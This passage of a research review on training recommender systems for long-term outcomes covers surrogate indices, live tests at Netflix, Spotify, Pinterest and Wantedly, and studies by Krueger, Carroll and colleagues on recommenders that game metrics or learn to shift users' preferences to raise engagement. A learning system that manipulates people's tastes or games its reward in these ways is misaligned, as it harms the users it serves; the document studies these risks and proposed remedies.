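| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, so the early effect was large and then faded. Extrapolating from the first six quarters would have given an estimate nearly twice the true effect, while the index came close. But with only three quarters of data, the index underestimated the effect by a third, and a researcher without the nine-year results would not have known that six quarters were enough. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a library that records which surrogates have worked for which kinds of programme.

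### How a good surrogate misleads

A treatment can affect the outcome in ways that the surrogates miss. Smaller classes, for example, may raise pupils' later earnings through social skills that tests don't measure. Athey and colleagues show that if this missing effect is at most c for everyone, and comparability holds, the true average effect is within c of the estimate. If the new recommender could change the chance of staying by up to 1 point through something the service hasn't measured, an estimated gain of 1.6 points would mean a true gain between 0.6 and 2.6 points.

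A surrogate can mislead even when it captures every path from the treatment to the outcome, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. This can happen when an unobserved factor affects both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, subscribers with a lot of free time watch more and are also more likely to stay. Suppose that in the streaming service's records, each extra day of use goes with a 2-point higher chance of staying, but that free time accounts for most of this link and the extra day itself adds only 0.5 points. Another recommender adds 0.5 days of use but lowers finished programmes by 0.2. The index predicts a gain of 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 points, but the true effect is 0.25 − 0.6, a loss of 0.35 points. Statisticians call such a reversal the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) adapts the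 method to data affected by an unobserved factor like free time.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that both assumptions require the relationship between early and late outcomes to stay the same. Surrogacy requires it to be the same with and without the treatment, and comparability requires it to be the same in the old data and the new. Induced shift can change this relationship, especially when a company trains a system to raise the surrogate.

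Suppose the streaming service trains its recommender to maximise the index. The recommender can add one day of use by suggesting better programmes, which raises the index by 2 points, or two days by sending a notification every morning, which raises it by 4. Training therefore favours the notifications. But people who open the app because of a notification are no more likely to stay than before. The old records couldn't have shown this, because nobody in them received daily notifications. Once the new system is in use, many subscribers use the service often but are no more attached to it, so days of use predict less about who will stay. The service can refit the index on the new data, but it must first wait six months to see who stays, the delay the index was supposed to avoid.

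A participant in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues gave a similar example of "metric gaming". A company finds in past tests that use after 7 days predicts use after 60, then sends everyone a notification every 7 days. Athey and colleagues make the same point about clickbait. Clicks that predicted purchases when ads were informative no longer predict them if the new ads merely attract clicks. They recommend adding time spent on the seller's website as a second surrogate. This helps against clickbait, but a system trained on both measures may learn to raise both without producing any sales.

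### Choosing surrogates from past experiments

An organisation can avoid the problem with free time by learning the relationship from past experiments instead of records of individual behaviour. Each experiment supplies one data point, which pairs the tested change's effect on the early measure with its effect on the distant outcome. If changes that added days of use also kept more subscribers, days of use is a promising surrogate for similar changes.

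Chance can create such a pattern even if no change had any effect. In some tests, the treated group happens to contain keener users, who are more active in the first two weeks and more likely to stay for six months. Across many tests, the early and late differences will then rise and fall together. Sigerson and colleagues describe one remedy: split the users in each test into two random halves, and take the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other. The change had the same effect in both halves, but the chance differences between treated and untreated users are independent.

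This approach needs at least as many long experiments as there are surrogates in the index, and few companies have enough. Companies also tend to stop tests that go badly, so they have little evidence on whether a surrogate can detect harm. The workshop's participants still preferred surrogates learned from experiments where possible, and thought even a few long experiments were valuable for checking an index. They expected an index to work only for the kind of change it was learned from, so one learned from changes to notifications could mislead a team working on ranking.

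They also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the same outcome. They generally agreed that a change's short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs, but the exceptions included changes to the quality of content. Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and other low-quality material for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered after three months. A company that relied on early activity would have made the wrong choice in the first case and probably in the second.

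The evidence that surrogates lead to good decisions comes mostly from routine changes. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared the launch decisions Netflix would make using an index with those it would make using two months of results. The decisions agreed in about 95% of tests. Of the launches the index recommended, 79% were right by the two-month standard, and the index identified 65% of the changes worth launching. These figures imply that only about one change in ten was worth launching, so never launching anything would have agreed with the two-month decisions about 90% of the time. Two months is also short compared with the year or more that listeners took to adjust at Pandora.

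*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested an index as the training goal for a policy that chose which customers to target. After the first month, the index's estimates of the policy's effect on revenue matched the revenue realised over 18 months. A policy trained on the index did about as well as one trained on the true outcome, though Sigerson and colleagues note that this comparison had little statistical power. A policy trained directly on the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

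### What Netflix would lose without one row

A programme may do well only because the recommender showed it to the right people, so a recommender's past choices distort early signals as well as late ones. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that Netflix uses to estimate what would have happened if an item had not been available. Part of Netflix's system chooses items partly at random and logs the probability of each choice. Analysts then weight each session by one over the probability of what happened in it, the same method ELF used on past decisions.

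Suppose Netflix can show a row of crime dramas to 100 fans of the genre and 100 other viewers. It shows the row to each fan with probability 0.8 and to each of the others with probability 0.2.

| Viewers | Minutes watched with the row | Minutes watched without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fans | 60 | 50 |
| Others | 20 | 15 |

Viewers who got the row watched 52 minutes on average, and those who didn't watched 22. Most of this 30-minute gap arose because the row went mainly to fans. Weighting gives both groups the same mix of viewers and changes the averages to 40 and 32.5 minutes, so the row adds 7.5 minutes in sessions where it is eligible to appear. Guo and colleagues multiply this by the share of sessions in which the row is eligible. If that share is 40%, the row adds an average of 3 minutes per session across all sessions.

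To check the method, Netflix removed rows in 11 A/B tests and measured the loss of engagement. The estimates explained 82% of the variation in the measured losses (R² = 0.82). Curators can now compare rows without running a new test each time. In another part of the system, a sudden fall in one title's estimated value led engineers to discover that the model was receiving faulty labels for it.

The formula works with any reward, including retention, but Netflix would still have to wait for the retention figures or use a surrogate. Retention also depends on hundreds of sessions, so the effect of one row in one session would be hard to detect. If Netflix removed the row permanently, viewers might also change their habits in ways that sessions with the row randomly missing would not reveal.

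## Do recommenders trained for the long run do better in live tests?

Netflix's estimates compare what viewers do within a single session, whereas Spotify trained a recommender on what listeners do over the following two months. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024) describe the system and two live tests of it in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*. Their running example is a hypothetical listener who searches for "podcast", discovers Podcast X among the recommendations, and still follows it sixty days later. They name three obstacles to learning from such a case.

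The first difficulty is measurement. One recommendation is a tiny part of two months of listening, so its effect on the listener's total minutes is hard to separate from everything else that changes how much people listen. Maystre and colleagues compare the task to measuring what one unhealthy meal does to a lifetime's health. The second is attribution, because several recommendations share the credit. One introduced the listener to Podcast X and later ones reminded them of it, and without those reminders the introduction might have been worth little. The third is coordination. The listener may meet the show on the search page, on the home page and inside a playlist, each run by a separate team that optimises it for immediate results.

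### What one recommendation is worth

Spotify's system is based on the hypothesis that recommendations matter in the long run mainly because they help people form habits with particular shows. It therefore tries to predict each listener's habit with each show, which is much easier than predicting all of their listening.

The listener's state has three parts: a list of numbers that describes their tastes, the present context (such as the time of day), and a history with each show. The history consists of several running averages, which the system updates every day:

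new average = α × old average + (1 − α) × (1 if the person listened today, otherwise 0).

With α = 0.5, a first listen raises the average from 0 to 0.5, and a week without listening lowers it to 0.004. With α = 0.95, the same listen raises it to only 0.05, but after a week it is still 0.035. Using both values lets the system distinguish a new habit from a lapsed one.

A "stickiness" model then predicts on how many later days the person will play the show. To fit it, Spotify finds everyone who discovered the show more than 60 days ago, anywhere in the app, and relates their tastes to the number of days on which they came back. The value of recommending a show today is, apart from a constant that is the same for every show,

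[P(listen if recommended) − P(listen if not)] × [1 + V(after a listen) − V(after no listen)],

where V is the predicted number of later listening days and the 1 stands for today. The general formula discounts later days, but Spotify counted every day in a 60-day window equally.

If the person has never played the show, both subtracted terms are close to zero. Spotify checked this with a group for whom it chose recommendations but did not display them. They were roughly a tenth as likely to discover the chosen show as people who saw the recommendation. For new shows, the value is therefore about P × (1 + V). Here it is for two shows with invented numbers:

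| Show | Chance of a first listen | Later listening days after a first listen | Value in listening days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity interviews (often tried) | 10% | 1 | 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 |
| Local history (often kept) | 6% | 9 | 0.06 × 10 = 0.60 |

Local history gets 40% fewer first listens than the interviews but brings three times as many listening days, so a recommender trained for the long run picks local history, while one trained only to maximize first listens picks the interviews.

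The subtracted terms matter for familiar shows. Suppose someone plays a news podcast on 88% of days without a recommendation and on 90% of days with one, and a listen today adds half a day of later listening. Each extra listen is then worth 1.5 days, but the recommendation is worth only 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.03 days because the person would nearly always have listened anyway. In Spotify's records for three shows, recommendations often had the largest estimated effect on people who were not listening much at the time. That analysis is correlational, and Maystre and colleagues report no live test of recommending familiar shows.

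The formula eases each of the obstacles. It excludes noise from other listening and counts only the change a recommendation makes to a habit, given how the rest of the app already behaves. Each team can also keep its own model of immediate responses and multiply its output by a stickiness score from a central team.

### Spotify's two tests

In the smaller test, each user saw one recommendation in a banner on the home screen. The test ran for a week in twelve markets, with 3 to 74 eligible shows in each, and Spotify followed the users for 60 days. The control group saw the new show they were most likely to try. Another group saw the show with the highest long-term value, and two more got simplified versions of the long-term method. All four methods chose the same show for 37% of users, so the results cover the other 63%.

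Over the 60 days, people in the main long-term group spent 81% more time on the recommended show than people in the control group and listened to it on 32% more days, although fewer of them tried it. The median listening time also rose by more than 80%, so a few enthusiasts don't explain the result. The increases in total time and listening days work out to about 37% more minutes per listening day. The system wasn't trained to increase that, so the chosen shows may just have had longer episodes.

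The test also checked whether Spotify's estimates of stickiness, learned partly from people who searched for a show themselves, held for people who saw it in a banner. The searchers might have been keener, but the predicted and actual habits matched almost perfectly.

Listening to one show could rise by 81% without increasing total listening, if the new show displaced old ones. The larger test therefore also measured total podcast listening. For nine weeks, Spotify pinned a row of recommended podcasts near the top of the home screen and ranked it either by the chance of a listen or by long-term value. Tens of thousands of shows were eligible. In the eighth week, the long-term group listened to podcasts for 1.7% more minutes than the other group. Over the first six weeks, they spent 6.2% more time on newly discovered shows, and 5.4% more of them made a "lasting" discovery, a show they played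 on at least three days and for at least two hours. So the extra listening did not come entirely from other podcasts, though it may have displaced music, which these measures don't cover. The gain took many weeks to build up, so an early reading would have understated it.

Maystre and colleagues also used the banner data to estimate how much the focus on single shows helps. They compared the control and long-term methods in three ways. One averaged all podcast listening over 60 days, and another averaged listening to the recommended show alone. The third, a structured estimate like the one Spotify uses, multiplied the share of people who tried the recommended show by the average later listening of 7,000 people who had discovered such a show. Even with 2.56 million recommendations, they could not detect a difference between the methods using the average of all listening, and its standard error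 was more than 350 times that of the structured estimate. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, matching the structured estimate's precision would take over 350², or about 120,000, times as much data.

This saving depends on the assumption that recommending one show doesn't affect listening to others. If half of the new listening replaced old listening, the structured estimate would be precise but double the true effect. The estimate based on all listening would be right on average but too noisy to use. Spotify needed the larger test partly because its training method can't measure this replacement.

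### A longer objective or a better model

A new recommender can do better because it is trained for a better goal or because it predicts better, and a test can distinguish these causes only if one is held fixed. Two earlier experiments with reinforcement learning at YouTube illustrate the difference. In one, the recommender counted rewards over the four to ten hours after a recommendation. Engineers corrected its training to account for pages showing many videos at once, and viewing time rose by 0.85%. Both versions used the same reward, so the gain came from better modelling.

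The other experiment, reported in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), kept the design and inputs of YouTube's existing ranking network but changed what it predicted. The old version predicted how long someone would watch if they clicked on a video. The new one added the viewing expected from the person's later visits to the home page, over a limited number of days. In a three-week test on a small share of users, the new version consistently increased viewing time per session. The result is more convincing because the control was a highly tuned production system, but longer sessions do not show that people kept coming back for months.

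Maystre and colleagues cite two other recommenders that looked even less far ahead, with discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9 per recommendation, or horizons of roughly two and ten recommendations. Using reinforcement learning doesn't by itself make an objective long-term. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) point out that two recent deployed systems, OneRec and OxygenREC, use it to match the scores of an existing ranking model. Their own method aims at reward over a whole music session, but they tested it on a public dataset of recorded listening with a simulated listener, not on live users.

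Spotify's banner test isolates the effect of the objective well, because both groups used the same model of immediate responses and differed only in the stickiness factor. That factor also added new information about each show, but a recommender can't be optimized for lasting habits without some information about which shows people keep listening to.

### Pinterest: learning from the rest of the session

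Predicting two months of listening makes sense for podcasts, where people follow a show. On Pinterest, people browse images ("Pins"), and each one matters less. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) therefore trained Pinterest's rankers on what people do later in the session, as a surrogate for whether they return.

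To choose the signals, the researchers looked at people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and asked which behaviour preceded a change to at least three active days in each of the next two. Only about 4% made this change. Briefly opening Pins on many topics seemed to predict it, but the relationship reversed once the researchers adjusted for how many Pins each person had seen. Saving Pins and exploring related ones in depth remained good signs. The predictions were modestly accurate, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70. The evidence is also observational, so the link may arise because keen users both save more and return more.

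The team built three rewards from these findings. The main one credits a Pin with the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it:

reward = w₁ + γw₂ + γ²w₃ + …,

where wᵢ is the value of the person's i-th later action. If a save counts 1 and γ is 0.9, a Pin followed by saves at the second and fifth steps earns 0.9 + 0.9⁴ = 1.56. The second is a penalty for Pins that people open and abandon almost at once. The third gives double weight in training to Pins that people engage with outside their usual interests.

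For the first two rewards, the ranker predicts both the later behaviour and immediate clicks and saves, and orders Pins by a weighted sum of these predictions. The team aimed for weights that improved retention while keeping immediate engagement steady. Each test on the home feed covered 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks. A session is "successful" if the user takes at least one action such as saving a Pin, opening a Pin or searching.

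| Change to the home feed | Successful sessions | Total time spent | Another effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for later downloads and screenshots | +0.36% | +0.10% | Downloads +0.7% |
| Penalty for quickly abandoned Pins | +0.16% | +0.35% | Unsuccessful sessions −0.40% |
| Extra weight for new interests | +0.10% | +0.15% | Saves on the home feed +0.42% |

The reward for deeper sessions also raised the number of weekly users by 0.1%. Pinterest then applied the reward elsewhere. Using it to rank related Pins raised successful sessions by 0.15%, and using it for notifications raised them by 0.14%. The share of searches that led to a meaningful action rose by 0.25%. Wang and colleagues report these effects as statistically significant but give no confidence intervals.

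Pinterest's first version of the penalty treated any Pin that someone left within one second as a bad recommendation. Home feed metrics improved, but longer measurement showed that engagement and retention fell among users outside Pinterest's core group. The change also drew activity away from other parts of the site. A team that looked only at home feed metrics would have kept the harmful version. The team then shortened the limit to half a second for non-core users and retuned the weights, and the number of active users rose in both groups. Because the team made both changes together, it is unclear which one fixed the problem.

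A month may also be too short to measure the size of these effects. Sigerson and colleagues cite an earlier Pinterest test in which a notification badge raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but only 2.5% later. In a YouTube test that ran for more than four months, the effect of more varied recommendations on the number of daily viewers kept growing.

### Wantedly: fewer departures or more matches

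Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, compared two objectives directly on Wantedly Visit, a job-matching site run by a Tokyo company. Recruiters there see a ranked list of candidates and send some of them a message, called a scout. The existing ranking ordered candidates by

P(match) = P(recruiter sends a scout) × P(candidate replies).

This aims for the most matches, but it gives popular candidates most of the attention. In the site's records, people with very few recent matches were much more likely to leave, while another match made little difference for people who already had several. Suppose a first match lowers someone's chance of leaving by 10 percentage points and a fifth match lowers it by 1. If a recruiter has a 10% chance of matching with a candidate who has no matches and a 20% chance with one who has four, showing the first candidate prevents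 more departures on average, because it lowers that person's chance of leaving by 1 point, compared with 0.2 points for the second.

The new ranking gave a bonus to candidates who had received fewer than three recent scouts and whose original score was above a minimum. The bonus was βγⁿ, where n is the number of times the candidate had already appeared near the top of recruiters' lists. With β = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the bonus falls from 0.2 to 0.07 after ten appearances. This decrease keeps the same few people from filling every list.

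The test ran from November 10 to December 8, 2025. Wantedly randomly assigned about 3,000 recruiters to each ranking. Ute and colleagues analysed candidates who had logged in during the previous four weeks and whom at least one of these recruiters had seen. About 20,900 candidates appeared to recruiters with the old ranking and 20,400 to recruiters with the new one. A candidate counted as lost if they did not log in during the test.

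The odds of leaving were 4.3% lower under the new ranking (odds ratio 0.957, p = 0.128). If 20% of candidates would otherwise have left, 19.3% would leave under the new ranking. But the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.90 to 1.01, so the test does not show that the ranking reduced departures. The estimate was more favourable for people with fewer than three earlier scouts, as intended, but no subgroup result was significant either.

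Ute and colleagues found no clear harm to other measures. The number of matches was 5.4% higher, though not significantly, which is surprising because the new ranking gave up some likely matches. Recruiters may previously have been competing for the same candidates. Among companies whose contracts ended during the test, the share that left was 0.6 percentage points higher under the new ranking (p = 0.77). This is not evidence of harm, but the test could have missed a small effect. Some candidates with high match scores presumably got less attention than before, and the test did not measure how this affected them.

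The design made an effect hard to find. Judging by the figures, roughly 14,000 candidates appeared to recruiters of both kinds, so whether each one left or stayed counted equally on both sides of the comparison. Among the roughly 12,600 candidates whom only one kind of recruiter saw, the odds ratio was 0.948 (p = 0.223). If the true effect is as large as the main estimate, a test would need over three times as much data to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

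Retention is hard to improve even on a very large service. *SWIM* (2026) reports a week-long test of a new ranking component on 5% of traffic at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 400 million daily users. Time in the app rose by 0.351%, but a seven-day measure of retention rose by only 0.048% (confidence interval 0.01% to 0.09%). A site the size of Wantedly would have too few users to detect an effect that small.

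### When everybody gets the new system

Companies run live tests to decide whether to give a new recommender to everyone, but the difference between the two test groups can poorly predict the effect of doing so. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies one reason. The two algorithms in a test usually learn from the same data, so each benefits from data generated by the other's users.

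Suppose a podcast app tests a recommender that tries out little-known shows (the numbers are invented). Its failed suggestions reduce listening by one minute a day for each person who uses it. If everyone used it, the good shows it found would add three minutes a day for every listener. In a test on 5% of listeners, it finds a twentieth as many good shows, which adds 0.15 minutes a day in both groups because both algorithms learn about the shows. The test therefore shows a loss of one minute a day, although a full launch would bring a gain of two.

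Brennan and colleagues found signs of this sharing in a large recommender that promoted recent content in some countries and not in others. Among the countries without the change, those with past viewing similar to that of the treated countries engaged more with the promoted content. Keeping the two groups' data separate would stop the sharing, but it leaves each algorithm with less to learn from and hurts the smaller group more. Assigning whole clusters of similar users to one algorithm avoids much of this loss of data, if the clusters have little in common with each other. According to *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025), full isolation is often infeasible.

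Another test design divides the content as well as the users. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) used it in a three-month study on one of the largest short-video platforms, and found that exploration made more new and little-known videos discoverable, which improved users' long-term experience. An ordinary test would miss this benefit, since both groups choose from the same enlarged collection. But *PinEqualizer* (2026), which describes Pinterest's system for promoting fresh content, points out that if content is divided this way, a test on 5% of users leaves them with only 5% of the content. Pinterest instead uses a long-term holdout for fresh content, and has found that later gains in retention outweigh the short-term losses from exploration.

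Spotify's method has a different problem at full scale. It estimates a recommendation's value by assuming that the rest of the app stays the same. If the estimates are exact, the theory guarantees an improvement when one team changes its recommendations and the others keep theirs. When several teams switch at once, their changes make one another's estimates out of date. For instance, introducing a listener to Podcast X on the search page may be worth less if the home page no longer shows it to them afterward. Teams can avoid this by switching one at a time and re-estimating the values after each change.

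On Wantedly, candidates compete for recruiters' attention. Only half of the recruiters in the test used the new ranking, so a popular candidate who lost scouts from that half could still get scouts from the rest. If all recruiters used it, that candidate would lose attention from all of them, and some popular candidates might fall below the level at which people start to leave. A test that assigned each region or profession to a single ranking could measure this effect, provided recruiters seldom search outside their own region or profession.

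Finally, the people in a test may differ from the people a company most wants to keep. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short tests include too many very active users and miss anyone who doesn't open the app during the test. Wantedly's analysis left out candidates who had not logged in during the previous four weeks, so it can't show whether the new ranking would have brought any of them back.

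## Can a long-term objective reward a system for changing what people want?

In live tests, a recommender succeeds if people listen more or come back more often. It can achieve this by serving people better, but also by changing them, for example by making their tastes easier to satisfy.

Suppose a reader of a news app clicks on five local stories a day. If the app shows celebrity gossip instead, the reader clicks on only three a day for the first week, but then acquires a taste for gossip and clicks on eight a day. A recommender with a myopic objective stays with local news because it brings more clicks today. Over 30 days, local news brings 150 clicks and gossip brings 7 × 3 + 23 × 8 = 205, so a recommender with a long-term objective switches to gossip. The extra 55 clicks are its reward for changing the reader's taste, and the click count doesn't measure whether the reader is better off.

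### When a learner acts on the incentive

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would raise the learner's performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner wouldn't pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Otherwise it is revealed, and a learner that actually shows the behaviour is pursuing the incentive. If the news company judges its recommenders by monthly clicks, the incentive to create a taste for gossip is present for both but hidden from the myopic one. A weak learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive, so good behaviour in a test doesn't prove that the incentive is hidden.

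Krueger and colleagues tested whether a harmless-looking change in training could reveal a hidden incentive. They tried population-based training, which adds an outer loop of selection to ordinary training. Many learners train side by side, and every few steps the method replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate.

In the first test, a learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, which both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, y₁ will be exactly zero in the next round. Raising the prediction for y₂ from 0 to just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the variance of y₁ in the next round. If both variances are 1, a learner that always predicts zero has an expected total loss of 2 per round, and one that keeps its prediction for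 y₂ just above 0.5 has a loss of about 1.25.

Ordinary training moves each prediction towards the most recently observed numbers, so the second prediction stays near zero. The outer loop selects learners only by their scores. When a learner's second prediction happens to drift above 0.5, its next score improves and the outer loop copies it. With large populations, the learners often ended up exploiting this effect.

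The second test is a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains half a point now and loses a whole point in the next round. A learner that always defects averages −0.5, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the learner was supposed to defect, and with ordinary training it did. With the outer loop, learners often cooperated, even when selection took place after every round. This is probably because a learner that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, so it tends to score 0 while a habitual defector scores −0.5.

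The same correlation can mislead a learner without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs despite a discount factor of 0. This happened only when the researchers chose starting conditions that favoured cooperation, but it shows that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. The benefit of a learner's sacrifice then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours learners that make sacrifices. In both tests, this brought the results almost back to those of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

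### A simulated news feed

The remedy failed in a more complicated test, a simulated news feed with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Putting a topic at the top of the feed makes a reader more interested in that topic. It also makes readers of that type more or less likely to return, depending on how much the topic already interests them. The recommender learns to predict which article a reader will click on and is scored on its accuracy.

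The researchers built some change in readers into the simulation, but selecting among 20 recommenders every ten steps made that change faster. Accuracy improved sooner, the mix of readers shifted sooner, and readers' interests moved sooner and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of reader. Better predictions could explain part of the faster change, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with selection had changed their readers more than those trained without it, but at low accuracy they had changed them less.

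Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes, and without the outer loop it mainly slowed learning. The copies of the audience become different over time, so what a recommender learns about one copy may be wrong for the next. The results depend on the settings, and hold when the audience starts out evenly mixed and changes faster than individual readers' interests do.

Many companies have something like an outer loop. For example, a team may train every version of a recommender on immediate clicks and then launch the one that keeps the most users in a three-month test. That choice could reward versions that change users, even though training on immediate clicks hides the incentive to do so. The selection pressure is probably much weaker than in the experiments, because a team compares a few versions a year, while Krueger and colleagues selected among as many as a thousand learners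 every few steps.

### Short-sighted training as a safeguard

The argument for keeping a system myopic is that changing people brings a reward only later. A designer who hides later results from the learner can therefore discourage every strategy that relies on changing people, without listing them all. Krueger and colleagues add that this allows good changes. A recommender with no reward for changing readers can still show them an article that changes their minds, whereas one trained to keep readers the same would be rewarded for avoiding it.

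*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why shortening the horizon helps only in part. A system can't learn a form of influence that takes ten steps if its training counts rewards only five steps ahead, and a short horizon may end before the influence makes up for the reward lost at the start. The paper also proves a result about long horizons for a person whose preferences can change once and never change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, causing the change becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. The gossip example meets this condition, with eight clicks a day after the change and five without it.

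But a short horizon also leaves out the later harms of influence, such as users losing trust in a recommender that shows them clickbait. Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

A myopic system can also change people without any incentive to do so. Samsun Knight's 2026 model of cultural taste (summarised for general readers in Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*) assumes that people enjoy a style more as they get to know it and less once they have heard too much of it. High engagement may therefore mean that a song is good or only that its style is familiar. Knight imagines a recommendation algorithm testing early hip-hop on disco and funk fans in 1978. Few of them like it at first, so the algorithm stops promoting it before anyone has had time to learn to enjoy it.

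Knight's model contains two kinds of faulty platform. One accounts for familiarity but plans only for the short term, so it recommends favourites until they go stale and drops new styles too early. The other assumes that engagement measures a fixed quality. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the second platform's rate of exploration eventually falls to zero. It may alternate between a good item that people have grown tired of and a worse one, without learning that people would enjoy the good one again after a break. Its predictions can be very accurate because they account for the boredom its own choices cause, so, as with a stable model, its data show no error to correct.

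Random errors can help such a platform by giving listeners a break from their favourites and exposing them to unfamiliar styles. In the model, listeners' welfare rises as predictions become noisier, up to a point, and then falls. Knight would prefer platforms to evaluate over longer periods, track familiarity and explore deliberately. The evidence is proofs and 1,000 simulated trials, with no data from listeners, so it doesn't show how much noise, if any, a real service should have. But if tastes take years to form, even Spotify's 60-day objective is too short to capture how they change.

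The engagement numbers in the gossip example could just as well come from introducing people to hip-hop. In both cases, engagement falls for a week while people get used to something new, then rises above its old level. Most people would probably welcome one of these changes more than the other, so a designer who wants to allow only good influence needs something besides engagement to tell them apart.

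### Predicting and penalising changes in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that developers predict how a recommender will change people before deploying it. A person's preferences are a list of numbers u, an item's features are a list x, and the engagement the person gets from the item is the product u·x. The method has four steps:

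1. Train a network on past recommendations and choices to estimate each person's preferences over time. The estimates have to explain which items the person chose.
2. Simulate a new recommender. Draw a choice from the estimated preferences, add it to the person's history, update the estimate and repeat.
3. Compare the simulated preferences with two sets that the researchers treat as safe: the person's preferences at the start, and those they would have developed with randomly chosen recommendations.
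4. Train the recommender to maximise u(now)·x + ν₁u(start)·x + ν₂u(random)·x, where ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of the two safe sets.

This objective scores each item three times. If an item does well only because the recommender has created a taste for it, the second and third scores will be low.

The idea was tested on simulated users whose choices were more predictable under some preferences than under others. A recommender could therefore get more engagement by moving users towards the preferences that made their choices more predictable. The table shows cumulative engagement for recommenders trained directly on these users.

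| Recommender | Judged by current preferences | Judged by starting preferences | Judged by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender produced the most engagement, but its choices had no value when judged by people's starting preferences. The myopic recommender moved people in the same direction, though less far. The penalty reversed the pattern for the long-term recommender but reduced its engagement by 30%, which a company might find hard to accept. The penalised recommenders were trained on all three scores, so their better totals show that the method can optimise what its designers asked for, but not whether real people would be better off.

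A developer who can't experiment on users would have to train and evaluate the recommender with the network from step 1. In the simulation, a penalised long-term recommender trained this way scored a total of 15.5 with the true users, close to the 16.1 from direct training. The network overestimated the total for the recommender trained without a penalty, giving 7.2 when the true figure was 3.4, but it still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

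The researchers chose a setting that would reward manipulation. Their method needs a good model of how preferences lead to choices, and random recommendations are only a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The penalty is cautious by design, so it discourages some harmless changes. For example, it would penalize a disco fan's new love of hip-hop unless random recommendations would have had the same effect.

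### Preferences before, during or after the change

The 2024 paper discusses which preferences should count when a person's preferences change. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob would score each exposure at −100, but after the first one he becomes a conspiracy theorist and would score each at +100. Three exposures are therefore worth −300 by his original preferences and +300 by his new ones. If each exposure is scored by his preferences at the time, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100.

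Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits influence people may not want or is so cautious that the system can do very little.

| Preferences that count | How the objective can fail |
|---|---|
| Those at each moment | The system gains by changing people so that later moments score higher |
| Those at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the system has even more freedom to influence |
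| Those at the start | People may be unable to change their minds, or may end up in a life they dislike |
| Those people would have had without the system | The system can't help them improve on that path, and may still influence them |
| Those at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Those at the present moment, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
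| One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the system may still move people away from it |
| All of them, with no version of the person worse off than without the system | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

Relying on a person's starting preferences to prevent manipulation has two problems. First, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and if he recovers by chance, it will try to convert him again. Relearning his preferences now and then may not help, because he will repeat the ones the system has preserved. Second, a person may hate getting what he wanted. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system optimizing for his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

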